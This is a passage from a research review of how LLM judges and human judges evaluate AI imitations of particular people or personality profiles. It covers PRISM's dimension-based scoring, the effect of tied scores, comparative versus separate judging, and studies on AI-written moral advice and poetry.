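| Qwen2.5, one overall score | 86.1 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1, one overall score | 72.8 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 96.3 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 89.3 | 67.0 | 75.9 | 60.3 |

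GPT-5.4 almost never confused a trait with its opposite, but it was much worse at distinguishing near misses. Its AUC was 99.0 on the easy set of opposites (a d_a of about 3.3) and 78.0 on the hard set of near misses (about 1.1). A developer who tested this judge only on opposites would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

People also found the hard set harder. Three graduate students rated 50 groups from each set on the same five-point scale, and their AUC of 87.8 on the hard groups converts to a d_a of about 1.6. GPT-5.4's shortfall should be measured against that figure rather than a perfect score. Some of the near misses may also fit the profile they are meant to miss. In the grateful reply, Eesha says she is overwhelmed, which a sensitive, anxious person could easily say too. A judge who gave it a 4 for the neurotic profile would lose marks without having made an obvious mistake.

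AlignScore, a program designed to check factual consistency, had an AUC of only 53.8 even on the easy set. This makes sense because a reply can have the wrong personality without containing a false statement.

### Do judges reward fluency?

The LLM judges' overall scores for near misses and correct combinations overlapped heavily, and many near misses scored high. People, by contrast, gave the near misses an average of 2.24 and the correct combinations 4.21. Li and colleagues attribute the LLM judges' poor results to "holistic appraisal hallucination", their name for a judge's tendency to overrate a fluent answer that is out of character.

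The experiment shows that the judges were too lenient towards plausible mismatches, but it doesn't show that fluency was the reason, because the correct replies were just as fluent as the wrong ones. To test that explanation, researchers would have to vary how polished the same out-of-character reply was and see whether its score changed.

Leniency also varies between judges. In a small comparison within *PersonaArena*, DeepSeek-R1 gave three models an average of 4.50 each and a fourth 4.46, while GPT-4o scored the same four between 3.29 and 4.17. LLM judges are not always more generous than people. Jeong and colleagues had people and an LLM judge rate how closely requests written in a model's usual polished style resembled a real user's. People gave an average of 2.23, and the LLM judge gave 1.63. The rubric's anchors penalized length and formality, which may be why polish did not help.

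### Three scores in place of one

PRISM splits the judgement into three dimensions: task framing (what the reply tries to accomplish), interpersonal stance (how the speaker treats the other person) and linguistic style (the wording). For each dimension, the judge model chooses one of three labels, depending on whether the reply is aligned with the profile, unclear, or contrary to it. For an agreeable profile, the stance labels describe an attitude that is warm and accommodating, flat or mixed, or blunt.

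PRISM doesn't simply record the chosen label. It reads the probabilities that the judge model assigns to all three and keeps the probability of "aligned". The final score is the average over the dimensions:

score = (P(task aligned) + P(stance aligned) + P(style aligned)) / 3

Suppose a correct reply gets 0.80, 0.55 and 0.60, and a near miss gets 0.75, 0.50 and 0.58. The correct reply averages 0.65 and the near miss 0.61, so the correct reply ranks higher. A judge limited to whole numbers might have given both a 4.

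With PRISM, Qwen2.5's strict accuracy on the hard set rose from 36.5% to 68.2%, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues conclude that judges are more reliable when they assess separate dimensions. But PRISM also replaces a whole number with a probability, and either change could have produced the improvement.

Two of their other results suggest that much of the improvement came from using probabilities. When the researchers described the three dimensions in the prompt but still asked for one whole number, GPT-5.4 improved only to 46.6%, and Qwen2.5 fell to 28.4%. When they used PRISM's probabilities for any one dimension alone, Qwen2.5 reached 61% or 62%. They did not report results for a single overall score read from probabilities, similar to the method Laubrock used to avoid ties.

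The dimension scores are a rough guide to what is wrong with a reply. People marked which dimensions each reply violated, and the researchers checked whether PRISM's lowest score, with Llama 3.1 as the judge, was for one of those dimensions. It was for 75% of the easy replies and 63% of the hard ones. A dimension picked at random would match at least a third of the time, and more often when people had marked two or three.

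PRISM needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so it is most practical with open models. Its scores are more useful for comparing replies to one profile than for setting a pass mark across profiles. On Li and colleagues' third set, which used invented characters such as Pinocchio, PRISM with Qwen2.5 had a pair AUC of 91.1 but an overall AUC of 84.2, while GPT-5.4 with one overall score had an AUC of 91.2.

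### How much of PRISM's lead comes from ties?

Li and colleagues do not report how often the judges gave tied scores, but the tie rate can be calculated from their published figures for the easy set, where each group has one correct combination and one mismatch. Pair AUC is the share of wins plus half the share of ties, while strict accuracy is the share of wins alone, so the tie rate is twice the difference between them.

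| Judge, easy set | Pair AUC | Strict accuracy | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, one overall score | 70.85 | 55.20 | 31% |
| Mistral, one overall score | 64.15 | 50.60 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, one overall score | 85.85 | 77.80 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, one overall score | 98.50 | 97.00 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.60 | 97.60 | 0% |

In nearly a third of the easy pairs, Llama 3.1 gave the same score to a personality and its opposite. Its strict accuracy on the hard set was 3.9%, also mostly because of ties. Picking one of the three combinations at random would be right 33% of the time, but Llama 3.1's pair AUC of 58.3 was slightly better than guessing.

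Each hard group contains two near misses, so the results give only a minimum tie rate, not the exact one. If GPT-5.4 gets one point for each near miss it scored below the correct combination and half a point for each tie, its pair AUC of 78.9 means it averaged 1.578 points out of 2 per group. It earned 2 points on each of the 44.6% of groups it got strictly right. If it had earned at most 1 point on each of the others, its average could not have exceeded 1.446.

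The remaining 0.132 must come from groups that earned 1.5 points, in which the correct combination beat one near miss and tied with the other. Each of these groups adds an extra half point, so they must make up at least 26% of all groups. Settling these ties at random would raise GPT-5.4's strict accuracy to about 58%. Settling every tie at random could raise it to as much as 67%, depending on how the other points were distributed.

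PRISM's 24-point lead over GPT-5.4 therefore shrinks to between 1 and 10 points, so more than half of the original lead came from PRISM's finer scores. The AUCs fit this explanation, since GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on the hard set, at 78.0 against 76.0.

Ties can't explain the whole improvement in Qwen2.5. The same calculation shows that settling its ties at random could have raised its strict accuracy to 60% at most, but PRISM raised it to 68.2%. Its AUC also rose from 68.6 to 76.0. PRISM's useful result is that it made a small open model about as good as GPT-5.4 at recognising near misses, though not much better.

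### Scores near the top and errors that judges miss

Ties are most common when a judge gives nearly everything a high score. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had people and LLM judges rate 55 invented police officers. On seven of ten criteria, including realism and psychological depth, the GPT judge's average was exactly 5.00 out of 5, so every officer must have received full marks. Those scores could not distinguish a convincing officer from an unconvincing one.

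High scores also make a judge look more accurate than it is. In *S2-MAS*, a study that simulates household finances, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six people rate 100 written personas against the survey-derived records behind them. Of the 3,000 scores, 87.8% were 4 or 5. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek and GLM, each came within one point of the human average in 94% of comparisons, so they seemed equally good.

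The researchers then planted errors in the personas by changing facts, adding unsupported details, removing important information or introducing contradictions. They checked whether each judge lowered the score that the error should have affected. GLM did so in at least 95.8% of cases for every type of error. DeepSeek did so for 76% of the contradictions but only 2 of the 24 omissions.

Agreement within one point is a very lenient standard here. A judge who gave every persona a 4 without reading it would be within one point of at least 87.8% of the individual human scores. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, for one set of dialogue scores, a person and an LLM judge were within one point of each other 94% of the time but gave the same score only 64% of the time.

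*MatrAIx* (2026), which builds personas from sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, had similarly bunched scores, with 84.7% of its human ratings at 4 or 5. Claude's ratings were within one point of the human average in 93.8% of cases, and GPT's were in 79.2%. Because the personas had no planted errors, these figures can't show which model would notice a wrong persona.

Kappa has the opposite problem. Yost and colleagues point out that kappa can fall towards zero when almost all the scores are the same, even if the judges agree. Neither measure can replace a test with known errors.

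### Can a judge recognise who is speaking?

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge who can't tell who is speaking isn't qualified to score how well a model plays that person. They gave models two lines of dialogue, named the first speaker, and asked the models to identify the second speaker from four or five described candidates. Most of the dialogues came from novels and screenplays, and the wrong candidates' profiles were similar to the right one's.

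The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and most others scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty volunteers, all undergraduates or PhD students, averaged 90.8%. The newest of these models came out in 2025, so the scores don't measure what the best models can do now.

The way the researchers chose the questions also partly explains the gap between models and people. They began with over 110,000 dialogues and kept only the 28,565 for which another model, Qwen-max, had at most 50% confidence in the right answer. The volunteers then answered questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative choice because it gave people the difficult cases, but questions that are difficult for a model may be easy for a person.

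One example is an exchange between Harry Potter and an unnamed friend. Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the friend replies to Harry by name. Gemini gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron only 10%, because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. A reader can identify the speaker by noticing whom Harry is thinking about, without any special insight into Ron's character.

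Gemini made this mistake by giving its impression of the speaker's tone more weight than good evidence from the situation. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in other cases and suspect that models rely on speaking style where people consider what the speaker is trying to do. An imitation that matched only a person's style would easily fool a judge that did this.

Two Doubao models that ByteDance had fine-tuned to play characters did worse than the ordinary versions, so playing a character and recognising one seem to be different skills.

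### Like a person, or like this person?

Jeong and colleagues took 1,000 conversations between people and a chatbot, hid the user's last message in each, and asked GPT-5 to reconstruct it from the earlier conversation. An LLM judge then scored the real and reconstructed messages separately for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. Two reconstructions failed, which left 998 pairs.

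The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, the two tied in 24.9%, and the reconstruction scored higher in 11.8%. With ties counted as half, the pair AUC is 0.76, which converts to a distance of about 1.0. The rubric separated real messages from reconstructions about as well as the friends in the invented examples separated Ruth's answers from a model's.

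But this rubric measured whether a message resembled those of chatbot users in general. A real user who writes long, formal messages and a perfect imitation of that user would score equally badly on it.

Another experiment by Jeong and colleagues shows that a model can become more like a typical user while becoming less like the particular user it is meant to imitate. They altered a model's internal activity to make it behave more like a user and less like an assistant. Without any individual profile, its score for resembling a user rose from 1.51 to 3.76. They then gave the model profiles of individual students and had an LLM judge rank four versions of each conversation by how clearly they showed features of the profile. The most strongly altered version ranked last in 38% or 39% of cases, depending on the type of profile, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

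### Real individuals and invented profiles

Few of these tests asked a judge to assess likeness to one real individual.

| Source | Who the model or profile represents | What the judge assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Six real influencers | Replies to followers, using notes from real replies |
| Jeong and colleagues | Real users of a chatbot | Resemblance to users in general (998 pairs) |
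| Zhang and colleagues | 35 real public figures, 40 fictional characters and users known from 200 chats | Whether behaviour matched the model's self-description |
| *PersonaArena* | Characters based on real bloggers, with private details changed | Role-play in invented scenes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly fictional characters, plus real speakers in educational videos | Who was speaking, or for the videos, the audience's level of expertise |
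| Li and colleagues | Personality traits and invented characters | Whether a reply fitted a profile |
| *S2-MAS* | Synthetic households based on survey data | Whether a written persona matched its record |
| Yost and colleagues | Invented police officers | The quality of a written persona |

PRISM's near misses are the most carefully made, but they differ from the correct replies by a whole personality trait. Ruth's neighbour could be as disagreeable and conscientious as she is and still want to keep the footbridge open. To tell their answers apart, a judge would need to know what Ruth thinks about the footbridge, and a one-trait profile doesn't include that.

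## Does judging answers one at a time lose what comparison would show?

In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often gave a correct reply and a near miss the same score when it rated them separately. It might have distinguished them in a side-by-side comparison.

The studies described so far can't settle this, because those that used comparison usually also differed in who judged, what the researchers asked or whether a real answer was present. Even the Dennett experts, who both chose and rated, didn't rate answers one at a time. They rated all five together, straight after choosing. A fair test would have the same judges assess the same answers for the same quality in both formats, with "How much does this sound like Ruth?" for single answers and "Which of these sounds more like Ruth?" for comparisons.

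The wording of the question can itself have a large effect on agreement. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people agreed 62% of the time on overall preferences but 92% of the time on named attributes. The researchers had selected the cases and attributes, so the gap may be smaller in general. On a single reading, 19 LLM judges showed almost no gap (76.7% and 76.5%). If a rubric with named qualities produces more agreement than an overall choice between two answers, the reason may be that it names the qualities rather than that it scores each answer separately.

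### What a comparison cancels

The case for comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at judging them in absolute terms (Walland and Benton, 2026, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*). His model, like signal detection theory, assumes that impressions vary from moment to moment and that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time.

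A friend who rates answers one at a time also needs a private standard for what deserves a 4. It does no harm if he is always strict, but his standard may drift, perhaps because he is tired or has just read a terrible imitation. Let σ be the standard deviation of this drift, in the same units as d'. Each separate judgement then varies with both the evidence and the standard, so the sensitivity a researcher measures is:

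measured d' = d' / √(1 + σ²)

With a true d' of 1 and a σ of 0.75, the measured d' is 0.8. If the researcher pairs up the separate scores afterwards, Ruth's answer has the higher score 71% of the time. When the friend sees both answers together, he applies the same standard to both, so it cancels out and he picks Ruth's answer 76% of the time.

Comparison also makes a judge choose between nearly equal answers. Suppose the friend's scores tie in 40% of pairs, but he would pick Ruth's answer in 60% of those pairs if he had to choose. Counting each tie as half a success gives him 50% on those pairs, which lowers his overall success rate by 4 percentage points. A finer scale could recover some of this difference without comparison, much as PRISM's probabilities did.

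In return, comparison gives up any absolute level. Researchers often turn a set of choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Adding ten to every score changes none of these chances. The best of five very poor imitations of Ruth therefore still gets the top score, and readers can't tell from the scores that all five are very poor unless the set includes some of Ruth's own answers.

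Something trivial, such as the order of the answers, can also decide a comparison. A friend rating a single answer may take off one point for a stray "I hope this helps!", but in a close pair that phrase could determine which answer wins.

### The same noses, different success rates

In sensory science, how well people seem to tell two products apart depends on the task. With the same samples, tasters do much better at picking the strongest of three than at picking the odd one out. This is known as Gridgeman's paradox, and Thurstone's model explains it.

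Suppose two samples are weak and one is strong. On one trial, two tasters both happen to perceive the weak samples at strengths of 0 and 1.5 and the strong one at 2. The taster looking for the strongest sample picks correctly. The taster looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the sample at 0, because 1.5 and 2 are close together.

Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation with 18 employees of a poultry research institute, who smelled paper strips dipped in a scented chemical. In each set of three strips, two had the same concentration and one differed. On separate occasions, participants had to pick the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. For the most dilute sample, two groups found the odd strip 54% and 57% of the time. The success rate was 80% for picking the strongest strip and 91% for picking the weakest.

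Frijters converted the success rates for six concentrations into distances and plotted them against concentration. The slopes averaged 3.90 for the odd-one-out task and 3.56 for the other two tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual estimates varied considerably because each came from only 54 judgements, but the task had no clear effect on the underlying distance.

Bi and Kuesten, in *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, provide code for such conversions. Their examples show how much the success rate varies between tasks when d' is about 1.

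| Task | Correct by guessing | Correct with a d' of about 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the stronger of two | 50% | 76% |
| Pick the strongest of three | 33% | 64% |
| Pick which of two matches a reference sample | 50% | 58% |
| Pick the odd one out of three | 33% | 42% |

This matters for judges who don't know Ruth. A friend can pick the answer that sounds more like her (the first row). A stranger who has one of her columns as a reference has to find the answer that matches it (the third row). If both perceive the answers equally well, the friend will get 76% and the stranger 58%, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that friends are more perceptive. The calculation treats likeness as a single dimension, like the strength of a smell, so the exact figures may not carry over to written answers.

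Frijters also included sets of three identical strips. When asked for the strongest, participants chose the first strip in 46 of 108 sets, the second in 40 and the last in 22. Frijters attributes this to the nose adapting from one strip to the next. The choices favored the earlier strips even though all three were the same, so researchers need to vary the order in any comparison.

### Comparing essays instead of marking them

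Comparative judgement, which Alastair Pollitt introduced to educational assessment, is a closer parallel to judging written answers. Examiners read students' essays in pairs and decide which is better, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a score for each essay. Supporters argue that people are bad at absolute judgements, but Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, consider the psychological case for this superficial.

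Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, isolated the effect of the judging format better than anyone else discussed here. They used 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds, which 16 examiners had compared in random pairs and 17 others had each marked out of 40. For every real comparison, Benton and Gallacher took the marks that one marker had given the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They then analysed these pseudo-comparisons with the same kind of statistical model as the real ones.

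To see which scores were best, they correlated them with the students' results in English coursework and in a separate English literature qualification.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's severity and spread | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
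| Two marks, adjusted in the same way | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo-comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons beat a single mark but did no better than pseudo-comparisons made by people who had never compared the essays. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the benefit came from collecting many judgements and modelling them, and that there is "nothing magical" about placing two essays next to each other.

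The study had results for only about 120 students, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for either format. The examiners who compared also had experience with this exam paper and the markers didn't, which should have favored comparison. A bigger problem for applying the result to Ruth is that a mark out of 40 leaves far fewer ties than a rating from 1 to 5, so comparison might still help when the alternative is a coarse scale.

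In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones replied by removing the statistical model from comparative judgement instead of adding one to marking. The raw scores were less reliable and less valid than the modelled ones. This fits Benton and Gallacher's view that much of comparative judgement's performance comes from the model.

The comparisons took 3.5 minutes per pair, so examiners judged essays about four times as fast as they marked them. Walland and Benton tested whether a simpler mark scheme could save as much time. Fifteen examiners compared pairs, ranked packs of ten, or placed essays in broad levels without choosing an exact mark. Placing each essay in levels three times took about 9 minutes in total, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with the students' marks on a similar essay. Comparison needed ten judgements per essay, or about 18 minutes, to reach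 the same correlation.

The three methods used different essays, and their correlations did not differ significantly. Still, the study gives no evidence that separate judgements on a simple scale are worse when several people make them.

### How random choices can look reliable

Comparative judgement also gained a reputation for very high reliability, partly through adaptive comparative judgement, a version that Pollitt described in 2012. In this version, software uses the results so far to pair essays of similar quality. This seems efficient, because we learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one.

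The usual reliability figure estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this figure, producing values above 0.8 even from random data.

This probably happens because an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared with other early winners. If it wins half of those comparisons, the model rates it about as good as a group of strong essays, although the whole group may only have been lucky. Early losers are likewise compared with each other. The scores spread out, and the formula counts this spread as real differences between the essays.

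Benton and Gallacher also had the essays compared in adaptively chosen pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs, but the adaptive scores predicted both outcomes slightly less well (0.51 and 0.58). According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one provider, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns, and another, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

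A developer who ranks several models of Ruth by pairing those with similar records could run into the same problem. Pairing models at random avoids it, but even a sound reliability figure shows only that the ranking is stable. If every judge prefers the model with the fewest spelling mistakes, the ranking will be very stable but show little about how well each model captures Ruth.

### Irrelevant features and LLM judges

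Benton and Gallacher found no sign that comparison made examiners more likely to favor long essays. LLM judges seem to be more easily swayed by style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had the same four judges, two Llama and two Qwen models, assess answers both in pairs and one at a time. The judges first compared pairs of answers to general questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts.

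When the judges compared the answers again, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewriting reversed the order of the scores in only about 9%. These questions had no objectively correct verdicts, so a reversal shows that the rewriting changed the verdict, but not that the new verdict was wrong.

Separate scores might be stable simply because they are insensitive. When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, the judges scored them identically 85% to 93% of the time. When the judges compared such answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. A judge that gives so many identical scores may overlook real differences along with irrelevant ones.

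Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers in which one followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Direct comparison and separate scoring both generally identified the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while separate scoring remained accurate. But a missing bullet point is much easier to detect than a near miss such as the neighbour's answer about the footbridge.

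The four judges were released in 2024, and two were very small, so 35% is probably a poor estimate for current models. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models partly because their choices were strongly biased toward answers in a particular position. They ran each pair in both orders with the judges they used and combined the results.

Tone can also be part of a person's likeness. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to consider only the formatting instructions, so assertiveness was irrelevant by definition. But Ruth is blunt, so an assertive rewrite may make an imitation's manner more like hers. Assertiveness is a distraction only if the judge is supposed to assess her opinions or reasoning.

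Comparisons can also contradict each other. In additional tests with two Llama 3 models, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 8% to 11% of cases. Separate scores can't produce such a cycle, because numbers always have an order. In the same tests, replacing a third answer with a different one reversed the preference between the first two in 7% to 17% of cases. So whether a judge ranks Ruth's answer above an imitation may depend on which other imitations are present.

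*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also checks whether a judge's scores agree with its choices, and treats disagreement as a weakness in the judge. But if a judge scores one answer below another and then prefers it when comparing the two, the inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict was right.

### Three measures of the same simulated people

*TwinVoice*, by Du and colleagues, seems well suited to comparing the formats because it tests models in three ways on the same simulated people. In the multiple-choice part, the model tries to pick the person's real reply from a set that also includes three wrong options. In the other two parts, the model writes its own reply. The ranking part has GPT-5 choose the most fitting option from that reply and the same three wrong options, while the scoring part has GPT-5 rate the reply against the person's real one.

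These are the results for GPT-5-Chat in the three settings.

| Setting | Model finds the real reply | Judge picks the model's reply | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 46.9% | 38.7% | 2.73 |
| Telegram conversations | 77.4% | 54.0% | 1.63 |
| Characters in novels | 89.4% | 52.9% | 2.03 |

Ranking and scoring put the settings in opposite order. All seven models that Du and colleagues tested had their lowest ranking result and their highest score on social media. GPT-OSS-20B's replies there won only 24.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, but their average score was 2.39, higher than any model's in the other two settings.

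Another possible reason, besides the format, is that the two parts compare the reply with different things. In the ranking part, a reply has to rank above three alternatives. On social media these are other people's real replies to similar posts, while for the novels a model wrote them from the personalities of other characters. In the scoring part, the reply has to resemble what the person actually wrote on that occasion. A reply could easily rank above three poor alternatives and still be nothing like the real one.

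Averaged over the settings, both measures put GPT-5-Chat first, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, with DeepSeek-V3 third. They put the other four models in opposite orders, although the gaps were small. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo came last in the ranking but had the highest average score of the four.

The multiple-choice results measure the model under test, not a judge. GPT-5-Chat recognised a character's real line 89% of the time, but GPT-5 chose the line it wrote itself only 53% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was better than GPT-5-Chat at recognising replies, averaging 76.2% to 71.2%, but slightly worse at writing them on both other measures.

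Du and colleagues also checked GPT-5's verdicts against those of three people, using 50 items for each format. Agreement was 0.646 for ranking and 0.591 for scoring, but these are different statistics, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5 judges better when it compares answers. The ranking figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.646 means that two judges make the same choice about 73% of the time. The scoring figure is Spearman's correlation, which measures whether two judges put the answers in a similar order. If GPT-5 scored every answer exactly one point below a person, the correlation would be 1 even though they never gave the same score.

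It is more useful to compare each figure with the agreement between people, which was 0.673 for ranking and 0.605 for scoring. GPT-5 came close to the human figure in both formats, and with only 50 items the small gaps could be due to chance. To find out which format works better, Du and colleagues could have had GPT-5 score the same four options separately, without showing it the real reply. They could then have checked how often it gave the highest score to the option it chose when it saw all four together.

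## When do the two methods give opposite verdicts, and why?

Judges sometimes pick out the machine and still prefer its answers. They may also rate an imitation above the original, or prefer it on one question but not on another. Most of the experiments behind these results used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The causes should stay relevant for longer, because they lie mainly in what the researchers asked and whom they asked.

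### Judges who spotted the machine and preferred its answers

Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral arguments from a person's. Because a machine could fail by arguing better than the person, they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide only whose arguments are morally better. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran modified forms of both tests with 286 American adults.

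Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about whether an act was wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. The researchers picked the best passages from 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempt every time. They also deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", because GPT-4 had opened almost all its answers that way.

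Participants first compared the passages on ten qualities, choosing one passage or stating no preference. Nobody had mentioned AI, and only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and participants went through the pairs again to find it.

The figures in this table are new calculations from the published results, with "no preference" counted as half a choice for each passage. The distances use the conversion for two-way choices.

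| Question about each pair | Share choosing GPT-4's passage | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more intelligent? | 65% | 0.54 |
| Which do you agree with more? | 61% | 0.38 |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 58% | 0.27 |
| Which is more virtuous? | 56% | 0.21 |
| Which is more compassionate? | 50% | 0.00 |
| Which did a computer write? | 71% | 0.78 |

Participants chose within the same pairs of passages both times and only the question changed, so the format can't explain why GPT-4 failed one test and passed the other. The results are also compatible, since participants could perceive a difference between the passages and preferred GPT-4's on most qualities.

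Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may itself have given it away, but one of their results is weak evidence against this. Participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly when an act harmed someone than when it only broke a convention, yet they identified it slightly less often (70% against 73%). The evidence is weak because there were only five acts of each kind. Word choice and length were more ordinary clues, and 70% of participants mentioned each when asked how the passages differed. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.

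A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. If that is right, polished wording may have both raised GPT-4's scores and revealed it as a machine.

Nobody had asked GPT-4 to imitate a student, so the experiment measured quality rather than likeness. If a model of Ruth Ansell wrote fuller and more considerate columns than she does, readers could likewise tell which columns were the machine's and think them better, even though the model was a poor likeness of her.

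### The Ethicist against GPT-4

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, with no significant difference in nuance, but they also often recognised which advice came from the AI. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which might help to explain both results.

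The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that crowd workers who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer Appiah has thought about at length. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed this objection by including MBA students and a panel of clergy and academics who work on ethics. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style.

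Some participants rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7, and others chose the more useful of two. The ratings showed no significant difference, but those choosing between replies picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The two formats therefore appear to disagree.

The disagreement mostly disappears when both results are expressed in standard units. GPT-4 leads by 0.08 in the ratings (95% interval −0.16 to 0.30) and by about 0.25 in the choices (95% interval roughly 0 to 0.5). Both results are compatible with the same small advantage, though only the one from the choices happened to be statistically significant.

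Telling people who had written what had a larger effect. In a second experiment with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues varied what people knew before they chose between the human expert and the AI.

| What participants saw | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27% |
| Both replies, labelled with their sources | 47% |
| Both replies, unlabelled | 54% |

The replies were identical in the last two conditions, so the labels alone turned a narrow majority for the AI into a narrow minority. Usefulness ratings also shifted. Appiah's replies scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's with labels and 0.11 points lower without them, though the 0.11-point gap could be chance.

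A judge's private guess can have the same effect as a label, as it did among Wade Foster's employees. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians could not tell GPT-4's psychological advice from that of expert columnists, but they gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. The order of the tasks therefore matters. Aharoni and colleagues asked about quality before they mentioned AI. If participants had first tried to identify the AI's passages, they might have marked down the ones they suspected, and the two verdicts would have seemed to agree. The Dennett experts made their choice before they gave ratings.

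Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". The ratings don't test this, because participants judged how useful the advice was, not whether it sounded like him. GPT-4's advice may have differed from his. In four dilemmas, participants were less willing to choose the AI after reading its advice than before. In those cases, Appiah had told readers plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

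### Poems that readers took for human work

Porter and Machery (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten poets, including Geoffrey Chaucer, Walt Whitman and Sylvia Plath. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*, they assigned each of 1,634 participants one poet and showed them five of that poet's poems and five imitations. Participants judged whether a human or ChatGPT had written each poem.

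Participants in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) were right 46.6% of the time. With more than 16,000 judgements, a score this far below 50% is very unlikely to be luck. If participants had no overall bias towards either response, their d' was about −0.17.

Ratings also favoured the AI's imitations when people knew nothing about the authors, according to a press release from Nature Asia. In this second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. Those who believed the poems were AI-generated gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, whoever had written them.

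Both methods gave the machine a good result, but a very simple rule would have distinguished most of its poems from the human ones. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of the ChatGPT poems and about 88% of the human poems, which corresponds to a d' of about 2.3. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human poetry.

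The two sets of poems therefore differed a great deal, but readers misinterpreted the difference. Porter and Machery argue that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers expected to prefer the human poems, so they assumed the ones they liked were human. Readers also used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the real poems. Two-thirds of them were not at all familiar with their assigned poet, so they were in much the same position as the strangers in Guo and colleagues' study who preferred a model to the real volunteer.

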